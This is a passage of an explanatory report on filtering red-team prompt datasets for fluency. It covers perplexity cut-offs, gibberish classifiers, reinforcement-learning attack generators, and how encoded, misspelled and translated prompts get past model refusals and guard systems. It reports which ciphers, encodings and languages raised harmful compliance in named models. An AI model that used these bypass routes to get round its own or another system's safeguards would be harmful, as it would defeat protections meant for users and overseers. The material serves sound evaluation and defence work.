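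A team can train its own gibberish classifier on a few thousand labelled prompts. But if all the noisy examples are harmful requests with optimised strings attached, and all the clean ones are harmless questions, the classifier may learn to recognise harmful requests rather than gibberish. It would then discard the fluent attacks that the filter was supposed to keep. Adding the same harmful requests, without the strings, to the clean examples prevents this.

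### Asking a language model

A team can also ask a language model whether a text is readable. In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) had GPT-4o score each text's readability from 0 to 5. Text optimised for low perplexity can still be nonsense to people, and Zhang and colleagues found that a readability judge can catch such text after it has passed a perplexity filter.

A judge of this kind can tolerate a typo because it can work out the intended word, but it has problems that simpler scores don't. It may follow the instructions in a red-team prompt or refuse to answer. The team should record these cases as missing scores and look at them separately, since a refusal doesn't measure readability. The judge may also mark a text down because it is offensive. To test for that, the team can score pairs of prompts with the same grammar and length but different subjects, such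 as a request about picking a lock and one about repairing it. The wording of the question also matters, since "Is this readable?" may exclude a Base64 prompt, while "Can you understand this?" may let it through if the judge can decode it.

The table compares the scores. Its last two columns list the mistakes each score tends to make, which a team should check for on a sample of its own prompts.

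| Score | Catches | Tends to miss | Tends to remove by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-prompt perplexity | Optimised strings on short requests | Strange endings on long requests; repetition | Short messages; typos |
| Windowed perplexity | Strange passages anywhere in a prompt | Repetition; strings much shorter than the window | Names, web addresses and code |
| Word-pair frequency | Tokens that rarely stand together | Nonsense made of common pairs | Rare names; misspellings |
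| Grammar checker | Spelling and known grammar mistakes | Unrelated dictionary words | Slang and informal writing |
| Acceptability classifier | Scrambled sentences | Grammatical nonsense | Fragments, lists and code |
| Gibberish classifier | The kinds of noise in its training data | Other kinds of noise | Text unlike its clean examples |
| Readability judge | Smooth text that means nothing | Encodings that the judge can read | Offensive or highly technical text |

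Wang and colleagues recommend using several measures to check one another, which makes sense for filtering. Windowed perplexity is a reasonable first pass if the main aim is to remove machine-optimised strings. A readability judge can then review the prompts that fail, so that none is removed just because it contains a typo or a surname. Fluent nonsense passes the first stage and so never reaches the judge, so the team should also send the judge a random sample of the prompts that passed.

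### Setting the line from ordinary prompts

None of these scores has a natural threshold at which text becomes unreadable. Teams usually collect a reference set of prompts that the filter should keep, score them, and set the cut-off so that only a small share would fail. If the cut-off is the 99th percentile, 1% of the reference prompts score above it and would be wrongly removed. Readers can work out this false-removal rate from the percentile, but not from a raw perplexity cut-off such as 412.

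The promise holds only for prompts that resemble the reference set. A cut-off based on 200-token Wikipedia paragraphs will be low and will remove good six-word questions. Harmless instructions are also an awkward reference for red-team data, because requests about drugs, weapons or malware contain rare chemical names and technical terms, which can raise perplexity even when the writing is plain. A better reference set mixes ordinary user messages with harmful requests that reviewers have found readable.

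Pooling can hide large differences between the kinds of prompt in a reference set. In a pool of 100,000 prompts, of which 4,000 are chat messages and the rest long instructions, a cut-off at the 99th percentile removes 1,000 prompts. If those were all chat messages, the filter would remove a quarter of the chat messages while the overall figure stayed at 1%. To avoid this, the team can set a separate cut-off for each length band, for example under 10 tokens, 10 to 30, 30 to 100 and over 100. It should also do this for windowed scores, since longer prompts have more windows.

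The reference set also has to be large enough to estimate the chosen quantile. With 1,000 prompts, the 99th percentile depends on the ten highest scores, and the true removal rate could easily lie anywhere between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The 99.9th percentile would depend on a single prompt. Jain and colleagues instead used the highest score of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Every AdvBench prompt then passes, but one odd prompt can determine the cut-off for the whole dataset, and adding prompts can only raise it.

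Changing the scoring model also changes a prompt's score, because models divide text into different tokens and learned from different data. Boreiko and colleagues point out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable. Recomputing the cut-off by the same rule helps but does not remove the difference. Jain and colleagues recomputed it for each of five models, and the share of ordinary instructions that passed the windowed filter still ranged from 84% to 98%. The models ranked the prompts differently as well as scoring them on different scales, and no choice of cut-off can correct a difference in ranking.

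A team should fix the scoring model, its version, the window and the treatment of context before it scores the reference set, and then score the red-team prompts with the same code. Very short prompts need their own rule. The first token has no earlier token to predict it from, and many programs skip it, so a one-token prompt like "yes" or "continue" has no perplexity. A program that treats the missing value as a failure will delete the prompt without warning.

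### The single threshold of 2023

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) provide an early and influential example of these choices in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, where they built an input filter to detect attacks on a deployed model. They ran GCG against Vicuna-7B for 67 harmful requests and collected 1,407 prompts, some of which still contained GCG's starting string of 20 exclamation marks. They added 79 human-written jailbreak prompts and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources, then scored them all with GPT-2.

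Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all exceeded 200 except the exclamation-mark prompts, which scored below 18 because repetition is easy to predict. Some ordinary prompts caused trouble by scoring ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases from the middle of a conversation, especially ones containing mathematics, code, misspellings, odd symbols or words from other languages.

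Alon and Kamfonas judged each filter by its F₂ score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms but gives more weight to the misses. If TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of ordinary prompts flagged,

$$F_2=\frac{5\,\mathrm{TP}}{5\,\mathrm{TP}+4\,\mathrm{FN}+\mathrm{FP}}$$

The best single perplexity threshold was 997, rounded to 1,000. It was compared with a threshold of 400 and with a small classifier that used both perplexity and the number of tokens, built with a decision-tree method called LightGBM.

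| Filter | F₂, all attacks | F₂, without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The number of false alarms can be estimated from the F₂ scores. The test set held 359 real GCG attacks, 23 human-written jailbreaks and about 26,000 ordinary prompts. If no human-written jailbreak crossed either threshold, the scores imply that the threshold of 400 caught almost every GCG attack and wrongly flagged about 260 ordinary prompts, while the threshold of 1,000 caught about 334 attacks and wrongly flagged about 50 ordinary prompts. The false alarms amount to only 1% and 0.2% of the ordinary prompts, far less than the paper's warning about false positives suggests, but attacks were so rare in the test that roughly two of every five alarms at 400 were false. A chat service could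 see a much higher rate of false alarms, because two thirds of the ordinary prompts in the test came from a single collection of instructions and only 4% were messages from conversations, where Alon and Kamfonas saw high scores.

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks, and its F₂ score implies at most two false alarms. It did so well because GCG prompts, which consist of a complete request plus a long string, were much longer than many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity. Because the classifier also used length, it could accept a short prompt despite its high perplexity, much as separate cut-offs for length bands would. However, every machine-made attack came from one program with one starting string, so the result provides little evidence about optimised strings of three or four tokens.

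The filter caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. This is a serious failure for an input filter, because those are attacks too, but a data filter meant to remove only unreadable text should keep them. Researchers tuned the thresholds in the literature on defences to separate attacks from harmless prompts, so these thresholds may not suit a red-team dataset, where every prompt is an attack and the filter has to separate readable prompts from unreadable ones.

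### Signs of a bad cut-off

Some mistakes can be spotted before scoring any prompts, such as copying a cut-off from a paper that used another model or confusing the units. A log-perplexity of 7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,100, so a program that applies a cut-off of 7 to plain perplexity will discard nearly the whole dataset. Another bad sign is a cut-off that removes a fixed share of the red-team prompts themselves, like the highest 10% or 20% in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*. A 10% cut-off removes a tenth of the prompts even if all of them are readable, and it leaves most of the gibberish in place if half of them are gibberish.

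Some problems with a score or cut-off show up in the removal rates. If the filter removes 30% of prompts under ten tokens and 2% of those over a hundred, it is probably measuring length, unless the short prompts really are less natural. A cut-off is also suspect if halving or doubling the chosen perplexity greatly changes the number of prompts removed. If the number hardly changes, the scores fall into two groups with a gap between them, and the exact cut-off doesn't matter much. A large change means that many prompts score near the cut-off, and the score probably can't separate readable from unreadable prompts at any cut-off.

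A person can read about fifty prompts from either side of the cut-off in less than an hour. If the filter removes plain questions and keeps obvious nonsense near the cut-off, the team probably needs a different score, because moving the cut-off would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

The most serious warning sign is a cut-off chosen after looking at the attack success rate. A team that tries a few plausible values can usually find one that makes its model look more robust, and may do so unintentionally. The team should finalize the cut-off before running any prompts on the target model.

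## Fluency requirements inside programs that generate attacks

A fluency requirement can shape a red-team dataset before anyone filters it. A program rewarded for writing natural-sounding prompts learns to write only those, so the dataset looks filtered even though nobody has removed any prompts.

Many of these programs are language models trained to attack with reinforcement learning. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target model responds, and a classifier scores how harmful the response is. Training then adjusts the attacker so that prompts that led to high scores become more likely, and the cycle repeats many times.

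### The training objective, term by term

Details differ between programs, but a generic objective looks like this:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda_G\,G(x)+\lambda_N\,N(x)\big]$$

Here π is the attacker, *x* is a prompt it writes and *y* is the target's response. *R*(*y*) is the harmfulness score, from 0 to 1. The reference model π_ref is usually a copy of the attacker from before training, and *D*_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the attacker has moved from it. *G*(*x*) is a gibberish classifier's estimate of the probability that the prompt is gibberish, and *N*(*x*) is a novelty score. The weights β, λ_G and λ_N set how much each term counts.

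An attacker trained on only the first term finds a few prompts that work and repeats them. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker three times with a reward for success alone. The trained attackers showed only 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's variety on each harmful request, while their success kept rising. The first term also doesn't favour readable text.

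The reference-model penalty is the usual way to keep prompts close to ordinary language. Written out,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big]$$

The KL penalty grows when the attacker's prompts are improbable under the reference model. It also grows when the attacker concentrates on a few prompts, because log π(*x*) then rises towards zero. A larger penalty weight β discourages both gibberish and repetition, but it also keeps the attacker close to a reference model that may be poor at attacking.

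This penalty lowers the reward for gibberish without ruling it out, so the same weight can suppress weak gibberish attacks but not strong ones. In an invented example, two attackers each produce only one prompt. One prompt is fluent, has a log-probability of −30 under the reference model and succeeds half the time. The other is a 20-token string of gibberish that has a log-probability of −180 and always succeeds. With β at 0.001, the reward is 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47 for the fluent prompt and 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 for the gibberish, so training favours the gibberish. The fluent prompt has the higher reward only when β exceeds 0.5/150, or about 0.0033. If the gibberish succeeded just 60% of the time, its reward would be 0.42, which is below the fluent prompt's even with β at 0.001.

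A gibberish penalty lowers the score of nonsensical strings. If the classifier gives a string a 90% probability of being gibberish and the penalty weight λ_G is 1, the string's score falls from 0.82 to −0.08. The penalty only works on gibberish that the classifier recognises.

The novelty term rewards prompts that differ from earlier ones, usually by counting shared word sequences and comparing embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). This prevents repetition, but it can also reward less fluent prompts, because random characters or irrelevant padding easily make a prompt look new.

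### One gibberish classifier in two generators

In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues used all of these terms plus a small bonus for randomness. Their attacker was a small GPT-2 model, and β was 0.001, as in the example above.

In Hong and colleagues' first tests, the attacker added a few words to the opening of a film review, and another GPT-2 model continued the text. They varied β without using a gibberish penalty. Higher values gave more diverse but less successful prompts, and no value matched the version with novelty rewards on both diversity and success. The comparison doesn't include readability, so it doesn't show how much gibberish each value of β prevented.

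Hong and colleagues added the gibberish penalty for a second set of tests, in which the prompts were instructions to a model, because they wanted text that a user might plausibly write. The public classifier they chose counts random typing, unrelated words and sentences with grammatical errors as gibberish, so an attacker trained against it will probably avoid the kind of English that a learner writes. They found the penalty easy to satisfy, and most of the text from every method passed as clean. They applied it to every method, so the results can't show how many successful attacks it ruled out.

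Some prompts that passed the classifier were unfinished sentences. The attacker sometimes wrote these against Dolly, an early open model, because Dolly tended to continue them instead of treating them as instructions. This is a real weakness in Dolly, and a stricter grammar requirement could have hidden it.

Fluent prompts can also draw harmless replies that the judge, a classifier, scores as toxic. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from the chat version of Llama 2, but one printed example is "What is the most important thing a child can do for a parent?" The model politely replied that the question was not coherent, and the classifier gave that reply an 85% probability of being toxic. When Lee and colleagues trained an attacker by the same method against the same model, with a different classifier as judge, no prompt scored above 0.2. The comparison is imperfect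 because the two attackers learned from different rewards, but it suggests that many of the 196 successes were the judge's mistakes. Any search that rewards a high score will tend to find such mistakes, whether or not the prompts are readable.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GenBreak*, used the same gibberish classifier to train an attacker that writes prompts for image generators. After long training, the attacker began to fill its prompts with punctuation, which made them look more diverse, and the classifier was poor at recognising the result as gibberish. They therefore added a fixed penalty of one point for any prompt that breaks one of these rules:

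- It may contain only letters, digits, spaces and standard English punctuation.
- Two punctuation marks may not stand next to each other.
- It must contain at least one valid word, and punctuation marks other than commas may not exceed 30% of the number of words.

Wang and colleagues write that the rules prevented the abuse, but the rules also penalise a lot of ordinary typing. "Wait..." and "really?!" both have adjacent punctuation marks, an emoji is a forbidden character, and a request in Chinese fails if the program counts only English letters. This may not matter much for an image generator built for English descriptions. A team that copied the rules to test a chatbot would be training its attacker not to write like many of the chatbot's users. Wang and colleagues discuss removing other parts of the reward but not these two penalties, so the penalties' effect on success is unknown.

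### Rewarding likelihood directly

Lee and colleagues, who want prompts that a simple filter would not stop, multiply the harmfulness part of the reward, *R*₁, by the prompt's probability under a reference model:

$$R(x)=R_1(x)\cdot\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

A smaller γ gives likelihood more weight. The attacker learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, which should preserve variety. However, using total log-probability penalises longer prompts. Lee and colleagues' short pharmacy request has a log-probability of −25.96, and their longer prompt has one of −87.53. If the two were equally harmful, the attacker would write the short one about 5 × 10²⁶ times as often with γ at 1, but less than twice as often with γ at 100. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that likelihood and harmfulness are hard to balance. The likelihood term is also stricter than their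 reason for it requires, because a perplexity filter averages over tokens and might well pass the longer prompt.

Their program then filters the prompts, keeping those that exceed thresholds for both harmfulness and likelihood, and trains a fresh copy of the attacker on them. This raised the success rate against a small version of Google's Gemma from 11.57% to 85.16%. Likelihood was already part of the reward before the retraining, so the gain is little help in estimating how much the fluency requirement weakens the attacker.

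In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, which removes the direct penalty on length. They measure it under the target model because they want to find harmful text that the model could reach while continuing an ordinary conversation. They also argue that low-perplexity attacks are harder to filter and make better examples for safety training. Their targets were base models, which continue text and have not been trained as assistants.

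The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, which continued conversations from Reddit. Typical perplexity here is the exponential of the mean log-perplexity.

| Source of the attack text | Typical perplexity | Unsafe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 21 | 2.6 |
| Attacker fine-tuned on prompts from a toxicity dataset | 34 | 7.4 |
| ASTPrompter, perplexity weight 0.25 | 39 | 39.0 |
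| Human-written attack prompts | 72 | 3.0 |
| AdvPrompter, another trained attacker | 83 | 5.7 |

The human-written prompts had nearly twice the perplexity of ASTPrompter's. Hardy and colleagues accept that likelihood and fluency differ, and a generator optimized for likelihood may produce prompts less like the attacks people write.

Hardy and colleagues also directly tested how a fluency term affects attack success by varying ASTPrompter's perplexity weight from 0 to 1. Lower weights gave more unsafe responses and higher perplexity. Yet among the prompts from any one method, those with low perplexity succeeded more often. These results are compatible because the second compares prompts that an attacker happened to write, while the first shows what training produces when it can accept less likely prompts in exchange for more success. A team that looked only at the comparison within a method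 could wrongly conclude that a fluency requirement doesn't reduce attack success. The experiments used base models and a single random seed, so the effect for a current chat model could be quite different.

### Staying close to an example

A generator can also favor realistic prompts without scoring their fluency. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) set aside strings found by gradient search because real users, even hostile ones, are unlikely to write them. They still consider such strings useful for understanding the limits of a model's robustness.

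Beutel and colleagues give their attacker an example request for each goal and reward it more when its own prompt stays close to the example in meaning. They found that the attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they also penalised length. They multiply the reward terms instead of adding them, so a very low score on one term makes the whole reward low. In the earlier example, multiplying the reward by a gibberish term could come close to banning gibberish.

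An attacker trained almost entirely for success had a 96% success rate against GPT-4 Turbo and a diversity score of 0.02, where zero means the prompts are identical. A version with the examples and a separate reward for each goal had a success rate of 89% and a diversity score of 0.11. The examples seem to have increased variety while modestly reducing success, but these figures don't measure whether the prompts became more natural.

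### Checking what the generator never wrote

Training an attack generator with a fluency reward leaves no set of discarded prompts for a team to read. The team can log prompts that score badly during training, as Lee and colleagues' program does for its own use. But the log becomes less informative as training continues, because the generator stops producing the kinds of prompt that score badly. To find out what is missing, the team has to run the generator again without the fluency terms in its reward.

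A kind of prompt may also be missing for other reasons, since training for success narrows the attacks by itself. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that attacks with a common opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than others, which gives training a reason to keep reinforcing that opening. A fair test therefore has to separate the effect of the fluency terms from the differences that appear between any two training runs:

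1. Fix the harmful requests, the target model, the judge, the novelty term and the number of queries. Train at least three attackers with the fluency terms and three without, each from a different random seed.
2. In the runs without fluency terms, first remove the gibberish and punctuation penalties and leave β alone. Then lower β in a separate set of runs, because it affects repetition as well as fluency.
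3. Score all the prompts with a naturalness score that was not part of the reward, since the attacker has learned to satisfy the one that was.
4. List the requests that only the unconstrained attackers broke. Read the prompts that broke them, and check the responses for the judge's mistakes.
5. Compare the length of that list with the difference between two constrained attackers.

Suppose an attacker with no fluency constraint typically breaks 20 requests that a fluency-constrained attacker misses. If one constrained attacker typically breaks 15 requests that another constrained attacker misses, most of the 20 could be due to chance. If that number is only 3, the fluency terms are probably causing the constrained attacker to miss real failures.

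Three runs of each kind may be too few. In Beutel and colleagues' tests, the curiosity-driven method averaged a 69% success rate over three runs, with an error of ±42 percentage points. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that an added diversity reward helped some runs and made others collapse. A team should exclude a collapsed run from the comparison and report the collapse, because a failed search provides no evidence about fluency.

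Even without fluency terms, the attacker starts out as a language model that writes ordinary sentences, so it may never produce Base64 or a random-looking string. If the test turns up no extra failures, the team can conclude that the fluency terms made this generator miss few failures, but not that unreadable prompts are harmless to the target. To estimate the worst failure, the team also needs a search that doesn't start from fluent text.

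## Handling encoded, misspelled and non-English prompts

A generator that starts from fluent English will rarely write Base64 or Finnish, so teams usually add such prompts to a dataset on purpose. A fluency filter can then remove them, because encoded, misspelled and non-English prompts all tend to score badly. Encoded text looks random because the scoring model cannot decode it, and misspellings create rare strings of letters. A well-written prompt in another language scores badly if the scoring model learned little of that language or if its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) handles the words badly.

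A perplexity filter can also remove one encoding that people can't read and keep another. Base64 uses 64 different characters. If a tokenizer splits it into two-character pieces and the scoring model gives every possible piece the same probability, the perplexity is 64², or 4,096. A request written in binary, which many tokenizers split into single digits, has a perplexity of about 2, because the next digit can only be 0 or 1. A cut-off of 1,000 would remove the Base64 prompt and keep the binary one.

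*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes finding encoded text more directly, by counting characters per token. Tokenizers give common words their own tokens and break unfamiliar text into fragments, so encoded English has fewer characters per token than plain English. But a tokenizer built mainly for English also breaks up text in other languages, so a team needs to identify a prompt's language before relying on this count.

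### The same requests in thirteen languages

Boreiko and colleagues tested their word-pair filter on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public red-team collection, which they translated into 12 languages. They kept the cut-off they had chosen on nominally English data.

| Language | Script | Requests removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English (original) | Latin | 0.3 |
| Finnish | Latin | 68.7 |
| Hungarian | Latin | 60.3 |
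| Polish | Latin | 52.3 |
| Czech | Latin | 51.7 |
| French | Latin | 37.7 |
| German | Latin | 29.0 |
| Spanish | Latin | 26.3 |
| Turkish | Latin | 17.3 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 1.0 |
| Japanese | Japanese | 0.3 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.0 |
| Korean | Korean | 0.0 |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that the filter generalises well on average, though less well to languages with many word forms. That conclusion is generous, given that the filter removed 206 of 300 Finnish requests. The losses also match script more closely than the number of word forms. Russian has many word forms but lost only 3 requests, while French, which they class as simple, lost 113. Every translation into a Latin-script language lost at least 17% of its requests, and no other translation lost more than 1%.

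This may be because the word-pair formula gives a pair a very low probability only when the first token is common and the second almost never follows it. A tokenizer built mainly for English cuts Finnish into short pieces of Latin letters. These pieces are common in English text but combine differently there, so many Finnish pairs get very low probabilities. The formula penalizes tokens missing from its table much less. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it gives every token that could follow a missing one a probability of 1/32,000. A passage made entirely of missing tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000 and pass the cut-off of 38,276, regardless of its content.

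The table probably includes some Korean, since web text collected as English usually contains small amounts of other languages. The tokenizer splits any character missing from its vocabulary into bytes, three for a Korean syllable. There are so few possible bytes that even a small amount of Korean would put most of the pairs in a Korean prompt into the table.

A filter that removes 0% of Korean prompts may be unable to tell good Korean from bad. A team can check by shuffling the words of some ordinary prompts, or the characters if the prompts are in Chinese or Japanese, and scoring both versions. A working filter keeps the originals and removes most of the shuffled copies. If both versions pass, the filter doesn't measure fluency in that language, and its low removal rate only means that it does no harm there.

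### Why the removed prompts may be the ones that succeed

A language model learns to read from text that includes many languages, typing errors and some encoded data. It learns to refuse requests from a much smaller set of examples, mostly in plain English. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) calls the result mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model may be more likely to answer a request the less it resembles the safety examples.

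The danger is greatest when a model can read a form of text but has not learned to refuse harmful requests written in it. An encoding that a small model can't decode may therefore work against a stronger one, so a low attack success rate on an older model is weak evidence that the encoding will fail on a newer one.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison. It has 440 unsafe requests written as plain English instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, and rewrites each one in 20 ways. A response counted as fulfilment only if it gave substantial help with the request, so nonsense counted as refusal. The table's fulfilment rate for each rewritten form is the plain English rate plus the reported change, so rounding may put some figures off by a point.

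| Form of the request | GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Gemma 7B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 30 | 22 | 18 | 67 |
| Misspelled | 35 | 30 | 30 | 69 |
| Uncommon dialect | 44 | 25 | 14 | 67 |
| French | 32 | 27 | 26 | 74 |
| Malayalam | 26 | 60 | 73 | 9 |
| Caesar cipher (shifted letters) | 46 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Morse code | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Gemma could evidently read Malayalam, a language of southern India, but rarely refused requests in it, while Mistral, which fulfilled two thirds of the English requests, could do little with the Malayalam ones. Only GPT-4o could make much use of the Caesar cipher, and it was less safe with enciphered prompts than with plain English. Misspelling had a smaller effect. Across the eight models that Xie and colleagues tested with misspelled prompts, it changed fulfilment by between −2 and +12 percentage points, averaging about 3.

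Pooling these forms can hide a weakness. GPT-4o fulfilled 42% of requests in ASCII codes, 46% in the Caesar cipher, 10% in Morse code and none in Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet. The average, including plain English, is about 26%. A filter that removed all four encodings would leave only the plain-English rate of 30%. GPT-4o would look slightly less safe, but the results would no longer show that it did worst on ASCII codes and the Caesar cipher.

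Two papers from 2026 test encodings on open models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Base64 succeeded at most 1.5% of the time on any of five models, and ROT13, a letter substitution, never succeeded. Deleting the vowels from a request succeeded 3.5% of the time on average and 9% of the time on Llama 3 8B. A person can usually work out text without vowels, but most fluency filters would remove it, even though it was the most successful of the three forms.

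In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), about 21% of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model's responses to Base64 prompts passed a threshold for harmfulness. *Fail-Closed Alignment* reports a success rate of 1.5% for a model of the same family and size. The first paper's low threshold (0.3 on a scale that ends at 1) may explain much of the gap. That paper leaves out ROT13 because none of its models could decode it, and drops Llama 3.1 8B from the Base64 test for the same reason. Excluding these cases is better than recording zeros, which readers would take for refusals.

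### Guard systems and encoded text

Many products also use a guard system, a separate program that checks prompts for harmful content. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) built a benchmark for these systems by disguising plain harmful requests. They put the request inside a story or role-play template in 3,557 prompts, had an attacker model rewrite it in 60, and altered the text itself in the other 548, using Base64, ROT13, reversed letters and similar changes.

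These groups make up 70%, 11% and 19% of the overall detection rate for disguised prompts by weight. A guard that caught every story and every rewritten prompt but none of the altered text would therefore score 81%. LLM Guard, an open-source product, scored 79.9%. (This figure appears under plain requests, but LLM Guard caught almost no plain requests in the results by topic, so the column headings are probably swapped.) Mariaccia and colleagues write that LLM Guard recognises some elaborate jailbreaks but fails on basic changes such as Base64. If LLM Guard missed all 548 altered prompts, filtering them out of the data would raise its detection rate from 80% to about 99%.

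General models did better when Mariaccia and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, whether plain or disguised. These tests date from early 2025, but older guard models that are still in use also miss disguised prompts. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 100 harmful prompts in each of several encodings. Neither model blocked any prompt in Base64, hexadecimal or binary. In ROT13, Llama Guard 3 blocked two and WildGuard blocked none.

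This affects data filtering too, because teams often use guard models to label prompts. A guard that can't decode a prompt may label it harmless, and the team may then drop it for that reason before any fluency filter runs.

### How large the language gap is now

In the best-known study of translation, from 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, those with little training text. The share that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Newer models do better, at least in widely used languages.

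*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, with equal numbers of prompts in each. A judge model gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for full compliance. Two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 in every language, but only because their providers' moderation blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Seven of the other twelve scored lower across all four languages combined than in English alone.

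The published gap understates the difference between English and the other languages, because English makes up a quarter of the four-language average. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so its average in the other three languages must be about 0.49. Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 both in English and overall, and DeepSeek V3.2 did slightly better outside English. The language gap now depends heavily on the model, so a team can't assume its own model does or doesn't have one.

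Evidence on less common languages is more limited. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to 35 of 375 prompts in five languages other than English, and to none of 75 prompts in English. The paper attributes the fall from 79% for GPT-4 to 9.3% for Llama to better multilingual safety training, but Llama 3.1 8B is a small open model and was tested on different prompts. The paper's highest rate, 24% for one set of Yoruba prompts, is based on six responses that a small classifier marked as unsafe and no Yoruba speaker checked.

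A low rate of harmful responses can also come from bad translation. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) machine-translated whole conversations and found fewer harmful responses in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in English. Replies in these languages were also more often unrelated or gibberish, so the paper suggests that poor translation, rather than the models' safeguards, may explain the lower rate. A fluency score could pick out the broken translations, but only if it worked in the target language and not just in English.

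Some benchmarks avoid translation. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write prompts directly in 13 language settings, starting from local regulations. The prompts are still tidier than what people type, because the pipeline rewrites many unsafe requests to sound professional or bureaucratic and keeps a prompt only if at least four of five language models agree on whether it is safe. On a sample of the prompts and responses that were kept, human annotators agreed with the models' labels 81.6% of the time. Teams that also need to test typing errors and mixed languages will find few of them in this set.

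### How exclusions accumulate

Fluency is often one of several criteria for excluding prompts. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied political censorship in R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their selection process resembles that of many red-team projects, although their prompts don't request harmful content. They started with about 85 million posts each from Twitter and Reddit and kept those of a certain length that contained a sensitive keyword. They then used GPT-4o to remove posts that weren't about China, weren't in English, weren't questions, or weren't clear and grammatical.

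After removing duplicates, Naseh and colleagues dropped any prompt that one of three other models flagged as harmful and kept only those that R1 censored. The final set has about 10,030 prompts, and GPT-4o wrote a tenth of them. They don't report how many posts each filter removed.

Each filter is reasonable if the aim is to study clear English questions. Together they exclude Chinese posts about Chinese politics, demands phrased as instructions, and questions from people who write English badly. The losses compound because the filters affect the same people. Suppose 95% of fluent writers' posts pass the language filter and 90% of those pass the clarity filter, while the figures for people who mix languages and make mistakes are 60% and 50%. The set would then keep about 86% of the fluent writers' posts and 30% of the other group's posts.

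The question filter probably affected the findings too. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects, so a set made up only of questions will overstate how often R1 censors these subjects across all kinds of request.

The same selection distorts their comparison of languages. They translated the final prompts and found that R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi, against 100% in English. English had to score 100% because the set contains only prompts that R1 had censored in English. The other languages could only match or fall below that, and any question that R1 censors only in Chinese was excluded. A red-team project makes the same mistake if it selects prompts that succeeded against a model in English and then reports that translation makes them less effective. The comparison would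 be fairer if the team translated the prompts before it knew which ones succeed.

### A procedure by form

A team can avoid most of these problems by sorting prompts by form before it computes any fluency score.

1. **Identify the language and the encoding.** Language detectors are unreliable on very short texts, and people mix languages, so the team needs labels for "mixed" and "unknown". It can find common encodings by trying each decoder and checking whether readable text comes out. The check is necessary because ordinary words can pass as encoded text: "test" is valid Base64.
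2. **Make a plain copy for labelling.** The team decodes, corrects or translates each prompt and uses the copy to check that it still contains a harmful request. A fluency score can be useful on the decoded copy, since a Base64 string may turn out to contain gibberish. A speaker of each language should read a sample of the translations.
3. **Test the original.** Sending the plain copy to the model would only measure how it handles plain English.
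4. **Set a cut-off for each language.** The reference set should contain ordinary prompts by people who write in that language, and the shuffling test should confirm that the score works there. If there are too few prompts to set a cut-off, it is better to have a speaker read them than to borrow the English one.
5. **Check that the model can read the form.** If it can't, the team should report that instead of a success rate.
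6. **Report each form separately.** For each one, readers need the number of prompts collected, the number removed and the attack success rate.

The team should score a corrected copy of each misspelled prompt for fluency and use that score to decide whether to keep the original. Originals that are kept go to the model with their errors. An automatic corrector may replace a drug name or slang term with a more common word, so someone should compare a sample of the copies with the originals.

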